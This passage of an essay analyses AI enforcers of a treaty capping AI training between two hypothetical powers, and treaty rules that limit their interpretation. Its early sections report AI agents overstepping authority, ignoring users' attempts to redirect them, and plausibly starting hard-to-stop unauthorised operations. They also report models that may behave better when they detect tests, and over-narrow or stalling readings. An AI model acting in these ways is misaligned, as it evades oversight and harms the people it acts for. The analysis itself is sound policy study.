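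AI agents can overstep their authority without a malicious user. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collects 44 real cases and sorts the pressures behind them into fourteen kinds. Twelve are ordinary features of delegated work, and the other two involve somebody trying to mislead or misuse the agent. In a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

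Agents seem to err less often by being too cautious, or at least people notice those errors less often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 instances of agents expanding a task without permission and 276 of agents taking consequential steps without asking, but only 81 of agents asking when they should have gone ahead. This may be because users are more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question.

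None of these agents was enforcing a treaty, and deleting a file is a much cruder act than misreading a clause, but the reasoning is similar. An agent that treats the user's goal as permission for whatever serves that goal would be inclined to treat the preamble's goal as permission for the third ruling, even if it did not want power.

### Looking for hidden aims

Before they armed such a system, the powers would want to know whether it had aims that its behaviour in tests did not reveal. Developers call a system misaligned when its aims conflict with those they intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe misalignment that is unknown and present across situations. The company bases this rating on its experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and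 tests of their behaviour. It judges that each of these alone would support a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

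The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Its main reason for reassurance, that the AI's abilities were very limited, does not apply to an AI enforcer, which would need greater abilities to police two great powers.

Hidden aims that appear only in some situations would be harder still to find. The situation that matters most is the enforcer actually controlling both powers' data centres, which testers can only simulate. A model may detect the simulation and behave better than it otherwise would, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may show only that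 training taught a model to do well on the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

Governments cannot be sure what human judges think either, as de Gaulle's nomination of Robert Lecourt suggests. An AI candidate could at least decide thousands of hypothetical cases before its appointment, which no human candidate would do. But copies of one AI system would probably share a bias, so they could not outvote it as judges with different views usually can on a court.

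### An enforcer that needs no obedience

Treaty courts depended on people who could refuse to carry out their rulings. Whether an AI enforcer would be in the same position depends mostly on what it controls.

If the AI only announced breaches, Eastland and Westland would decide how to respond, and they could disregard the third ruling as governments disregarded unwelcome judgments. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also leaves enforcement to states. According to MIRI, the draft provides for sanctions and, if other methods fail, acknowledges a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence. Under such a treaty, an interpreter that read the terms broadly would gain no weapons, but its reading could give one power a legal ground for attacking the other.

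An enforcer that can cut the electricity itself does not have to persuade anyone in Eastland. It may also be hard to correct while it acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with AI agents, finds that as agents become more autonomous, people tend to control them less by correcting them along the way and more by setting limits beforehand or stopping them afterwards. In some incidents the agent did not respond when users tried to redirect it, and stopped only when somebody intervened from outside.

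METR judged that AI agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means and motive to start a small unauthorised operation inside an AI company, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected operations that were harder to shut down to become much more plausible within months.

An enforcer between rivals would need to be designed with some of this resistance to being disabled, because otherwise Eastland could disable it on the day Eastland decided to cheat. It is hard to build a system that neither power can stop alone but both can stop together. If the powers make it too resistant, it will lack the last check that restrained human courts.

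Leaving is hard for a different reason. If Eastland gave notice, Westland would probably take it as a sign that Eastland meant to build a dangerous system, and might respond before the notice expired. The enforcer might also have to decide whether the notice was valid. Fujimori's government could ignore the Inter-American Court's ruling on the terms of Peru's exit, but an armed enforcer could back a similar ruling by keeping control of Eastland's data centres.

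*Freeing Thucydides* describes a hypothetical enforcer with this kind of power. The sixth premise would be closer to true for that enforcer than for any treaty court, whose rulings governments could usually disobey if they accepted the consequences. The first four premises either are familiar from human courts or concern things the powers can influence when they write the treaty. The case for expecting more expansion from an AI enforcer than from a court therefore rests mainly on force and the number of decisions, and much less on evidence that AI systems seek power.

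### The opposite failure: reading too narrowly

Suppose the enforcer had decided the first case the other way and held that a "training run" means one continuous computation. No company would then break the treaty by training its model during ordinary use. After a year, the Eastland company would have used about $3.65 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than three and a half times the cap. Westland's companies would copy the method. Both powers would fully comply with the treaty, but it would no longer limit anything important.

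Developers who try to prevent overreach could make this failure more likely. If training penalises a system whenever it exceeds its instructions, the system may learn to choose the narrowest defensible reading of them. A system that learns to ask about every doubtful case can fail in the same way, because a party that benefits from delay can leave the questions unanswered.

Human adjudicators have also read treaties too narrowly, at least in the view of the Swiss government after *SGS v Pakistan*. The Andean Tribunal kept to the limits its founders set, and Alter and Helfer write that this contributed to a shortage of cases in its early years. The member governments relaxed those limits in 1996, but they might not have if the limits had favoured one of them.

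A narrow ruling on the training cap would favour Eastland, at least at first. Correcting it would require Eastland's consent, so the joint-decision trap makes readings that strip a treaty of its effect hard to correct, as it does readings that expand the treaty. Westland's best remaining threat would be to leave, and it would have less to lose by doing so once the treaty no longer protected it.

Governments sometimes treat narrow readings as the safe choice because the parties can add rules later but may be unable to take power back from an armed enforcer. That is a good reason for caution about the second and third rulings, but a weaker one for the first, where waiting does harm that later rules cannot fully undo. If the powers needed two years to agree that training during ordinary use counts towards the cap, Eastland would by then have trained a model with more than seven times the permitted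 computation, and Westland would have no easy way to confirm that Eastland had deleted every copy.

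## Rules that keep interpretation with the parties

Eastland and Westland might want to keep one of the enforcer's three rulings on the training cap, the adding-up ruling, which counted all updates to one model as a single run. They might want to prevent the inspection ruling, which opened every large AI service's records, and the efficiency ruling, which banned a small run that the treaty's text allowed. They could write rules into the treaty that reserve some of the power to interpret it for themselves. Each rule has a drawback, often that it gives one of the powers a way to escape its obligations.

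### Sending new cases back to the parties

The treaty could require the enforcer to refer to both governments any case that the text doesn't settle. This would prevent the enforcer from gradually making law by filling gaps, but the governments would also need a rule that applies while they negotiate.

The United States and the Soviet Union had no clear rule of this kind in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The negotiators foresaw defences "based on other physical principles", according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that an agreed statement required the two governments to discuss limits on such systems in a joint commission.

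On 6 October 1985 President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of such systems (Harbour, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). The next day the arms control adviser Paul Nitze pointed out in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that officials had been telling Congress and America's allies otherwise. They had said that the treaty's bans covered substitutes for missiles, launchers and radars, whatever physical principles these used. Supporters of the new reading replied that the agreed statement would be superfluous if the bans already covered future technology, an argument that appears in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a document from the CIA's archive.

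A safe interim rule forbids only what the parties could not undo later. Eastland's company needed a hundred days of training to reach the cap. If Westland raised the question on day ten, the treaty could let the training continue but stop it at the cap until the governments answered. The governments would have ninety days before the rule held Eastland back. After that, Westland would benefit from not answering, so the treaty would also need a deadline after which somebody else decides.

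Referral works only for a small number of cases, since an enforcer that faced 365 open cases a year would send ministers one a day. The enforcer would also choose which cases to refer. If it thought the cap clearly covered efficient training, it would not refer that question. The powers could reduce this risk by referring cases themselves and checking a random sample of those the enforcer did not refer.

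### Limiting what each ruling can do

Under the statute of the International Court of Justice, a decision binds only the parties to the case and only in that case. An AI enforcer could follow such a rule more strictly than human judges, because the powers could restart it without its earlier rulings. If they had done so, it could not have cited the adding-up ruling to justify the efficiency ruling.

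But companies would find it harder to predict what the treaty allows, and complainants who lost could try the same argument again, as investors do with successive tribunals.

The treaty could instead require the enforcer to choose the narrower obligation whenever the text is unclear, a principle that lawyers call *in dubio mitius*. This would offset a tendency to read the treaty broadly, but it would also block the adding-up ruling. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty against superintelligence tends towards broad coverage instead. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It also defines AI broadly, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop other methods it wouldn't cover.

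By one estimate, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would come to permit abilities that at first required 243 times the computation it allows. Narrow readings would weaken the cap further.

A more selective presumption would cover the enforcer's powers but not the parties' duties. The enforcer would interpret the text in the ordinary way for the adding-up ruling, which is about what companies may do, but it would need clear support in the text for the inspection ruling, which is about what the enforcer itself may do. The drawback is that companies could move their training where the meters cannot detect it, and the enforcer could only tell the governments and wait for them to act.

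### Readings that expire

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would run the agreement from day to day. If delay posed a security risk, the head of that body could immediately change the computation limits or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the first council members, and each member would have a veto.

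Making rulings expire unless both parties renew them reverses the joint-decision trap, because the loser of a ruling can block its renewal. Westland would let the efficiency ruling lapse, and Eastland would let the adding-up ruling lapse. Expiry would therefore remove unwelcome expansions of authority, but also sound rulings that hurt one side.

A proposal for rules built into computer hardware tries to soften this effect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips with a tamper-proof processor that can block forbidden computations. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a group of major states must all sign any change. Each set of rules expires after, for example, three months, but a majority can extend the existing set so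 that one state cannot use the threat of expiry as leverage over the others.

The expiry period also determines how quickly a correction takes effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if chips need a new licence every three months, their owners can ignore a correction for that long. It also suggests different voting thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range.

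Two powers have no majority short of unanimity, so the rules must either let each power overturn a ruling alone or require both to agree. A threshold in between would mean giving votes to other states, and the two powers might refuse to be outvoted on a matter of survival.

### A human tribunal for AI agents

The powers could let AI systems enforce the agreement and have people interpret it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a specialised tribunal whose judgments AI agents would follow. The tribunal would rule on incidents in which an agent might have broken the treaty, and on hypothetical cases, to guide agents before a problem arose. The article's precedents include the tribunal that interprets the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and relies heavily on its own earlier decisions.

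The tribunal would make agents less likely to reach a bizarre reading on their own, but it would be slower than an AI judge. As the case law grew, agents could extrapolate from it to new situations, which would return some of the interpretation to them. An agent that knew the adding-up and inspection rulings might infer the efficiency ruling.

The article warns that such a tribunal could stray too far from what the governments intended. The agents' behaviour would then change with the treaty's meaning, and states might withdraw and negotiate a new treaty. The article cites the conflict over the WTO Appellate Body as a sign of the risks of poor design. It also argues that a tribunal that can change its judgments has an advantage, because agents would not be locked into a text written at one moment.

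According to the article, these trade-offs are not unique to AI. But drift would probably do more harm here than in an ordinary court, because agents could apply a new doctrine on the day of the judgment, while national courts took years to accept the supremacy of European law. The treaty could delay each judgment's effect on the agents by, say, sixty days, so that the governments would have time to jointly set the judgment aside, much as the NAFTA trade ministers corrected a tribunal's reading in 2001.

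The tribunal would also need a rule for vacant seats, so that one government could not shut it down by vetoing appointments, as the United States did at the WTO. But if judges stay until they are replaced, a government that likes their rulings can keep them in office by blocking new appointments.

### Clauses that a machine can check

Another approach is to leave less to interpret. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes how parties could write an agreement in a formal language and bind an AI agent to it. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep every clause true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The paper proves that the clauses then hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. This result assumes, among other things, that the Airlock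 works as specified and that its models cover everything the agent's tools can do.

For example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family that will pay at most 2,000 euros and wants hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the contract, and the Airlock rejects it.

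Eastland and Westland could put their enforcer under such a contract. Before the enforcer cut a data centre's electricity, it would have to prove that the meters showed a single run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. It could not have acted on the efficiency ruling, because the run in that case stayed below the cap.

The proof does not show that the parties wrote the right clause. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Every booking could satisfy the contract and leave the family with a useless trip. They call the missing condition adequacy:

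$$\text{accurate records} \;\wedge\; \text{clauses satisfied} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{intended protection holds}$$

Mathematicians can prove this for a protection that the parties have stated precisely, but they can't prove that the statement matches what the parties wanted. A formal training cap would need to define a single run, which Eastland and Westland had left undefined. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. That clearly includes training during ordinary use, but it is unclear whether ten million small updates count as one process or ten million.

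Some clauses also require a judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an expert when they sign, for example a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. These clauses therefore still depend on an interpreter, although the contract can record its answers so that nobody gets a better one by asking again. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could search a draft for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody wants. They leave testing to later work, and the search would help most with gaps that someone can imagine before signing.

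### Fixed terms and exit

If the parties cannot correct an interpretation, they can leave the treaty or let it end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight comparable treaty regimes, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly regulated how a single state could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

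Several arms control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal. In a dispute like that, an AI enforcer would have to decide whether to keep applying the treaty to a state that said it had left.

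Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI training last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods this short.

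This exit clause exists mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. Without such a country, Finke would omit the clause, partly because the naval treaty, which no party could leave for about fourteen years, was relatively successful. That precedent is weak because several parties violated the treaty in letter or spirit before Japan ended it.

Finke also assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's AI development. If an enforcer can, notice of withdrawal means little unless the enforcer releases its control of the data centres on the agreed date. Even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave, so somebody would still have to decide whether either condition is met.

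### Correction against commitment

Suppose Eastland already has the data centres for an unlimited training run, and Westland would need twelve months to build its own. If the treaty allows exit with four months' notice, Eastland gains an eight-month head start by leaving. With twelve months' notice, it gains none. But each power would then have to spend a year under any ruling it found intolerable, so the longer notice also weakens the threat of leaving as a check on the enforcer.

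Making rulings easy to reverse creates the same problem. If either power could cancel a ruling alone, the enforcer could not expand its mandate, but Eastland could also cancel the adding-up ruling and continue training. The powers wanted an enforcer because neither trusted the other to keep the agreement when it became inconvenient.

Stronger enforcement does not always make a commitment more stable, however. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares the value of staying in an agreement with the value of being first to break it. In a simple version, staying is worth 1, winning the race that follows is worth *v*, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first to defect wins with probability *q* and the race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, staying is better when

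$$q \times v \times (1-p) < 1$$

With *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 75 per cent, a risk of catastrophe above about 11 per cent is enough to keep both sides in the agreement. If the rival can respond faster and *q* falls to two thirds, any risk at all is enough.

For this reason, according to the proposal, an agreement that only verifies compliance is likely to be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce. When one side cheats under a verification agreement, the other can immediately abandon the limits too. If the chips enforced the rules, a state could secretly disable enforcement on its own chips and race against a rival whose chips were still restricted. Enforced rules would be safer, according to the proposal, if a few hours of cheating could decide the race, which it described as implausible as of 2025.

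The training rulings show how differently the rules work:

| Rule | Adding-up ruling | Inspection ruling | Efficiency ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to both powers | They decide | They decide | Stands if the enforcer sees no gap |
| Rulings bind one case only | Binds one company | Cannot cover every service | Loses the precedent behind it |
| Narrow reading of duties and powers | Falls | Falls | Falls |
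| Narrow reading of the enforcer's powers only | Stands | Falls | Loses the records behind it |
| Expiry unless both powers renew | Eastland lets it lapse | Lapses unless both want it | Westland lets it lapse |
| Reversal only if both powers agree | Stands | May fall | Stands |

A narrow reading of the enforcer's powers comes closest to what both parties might have wanted. It also works well alongside a rule requiring a formal proof before each power cut. That rule would block the efficiency ruling even if the enforcer found its evidence elsewhere.

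Other combinations of these rules conflict. Agents cannot follow a tribunal's case law if each judgment binds only one case or expires after thirty days. A presumption in favor of the narrower obligation would let Eastland train past the cap while the governments negotiate, whereas a safe interim rule would stop it at the cap. Formal clauses make rulings more predictable but harder to correct, because the parties must agree on new definitions whenever technology changes.

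Exit and correction can partly replace each other. A government can more easily accept a long notice period for leaving if the enforcer's new powers expire unless both governments renew them, and it can more easily accept rulings that are hard to reverse if it can leave soon. Making both exit and correction hard may leave the governments unable to stop an enforcer that has gone wrong, but making both easy leaves Westland with little more than Eastland's promise.
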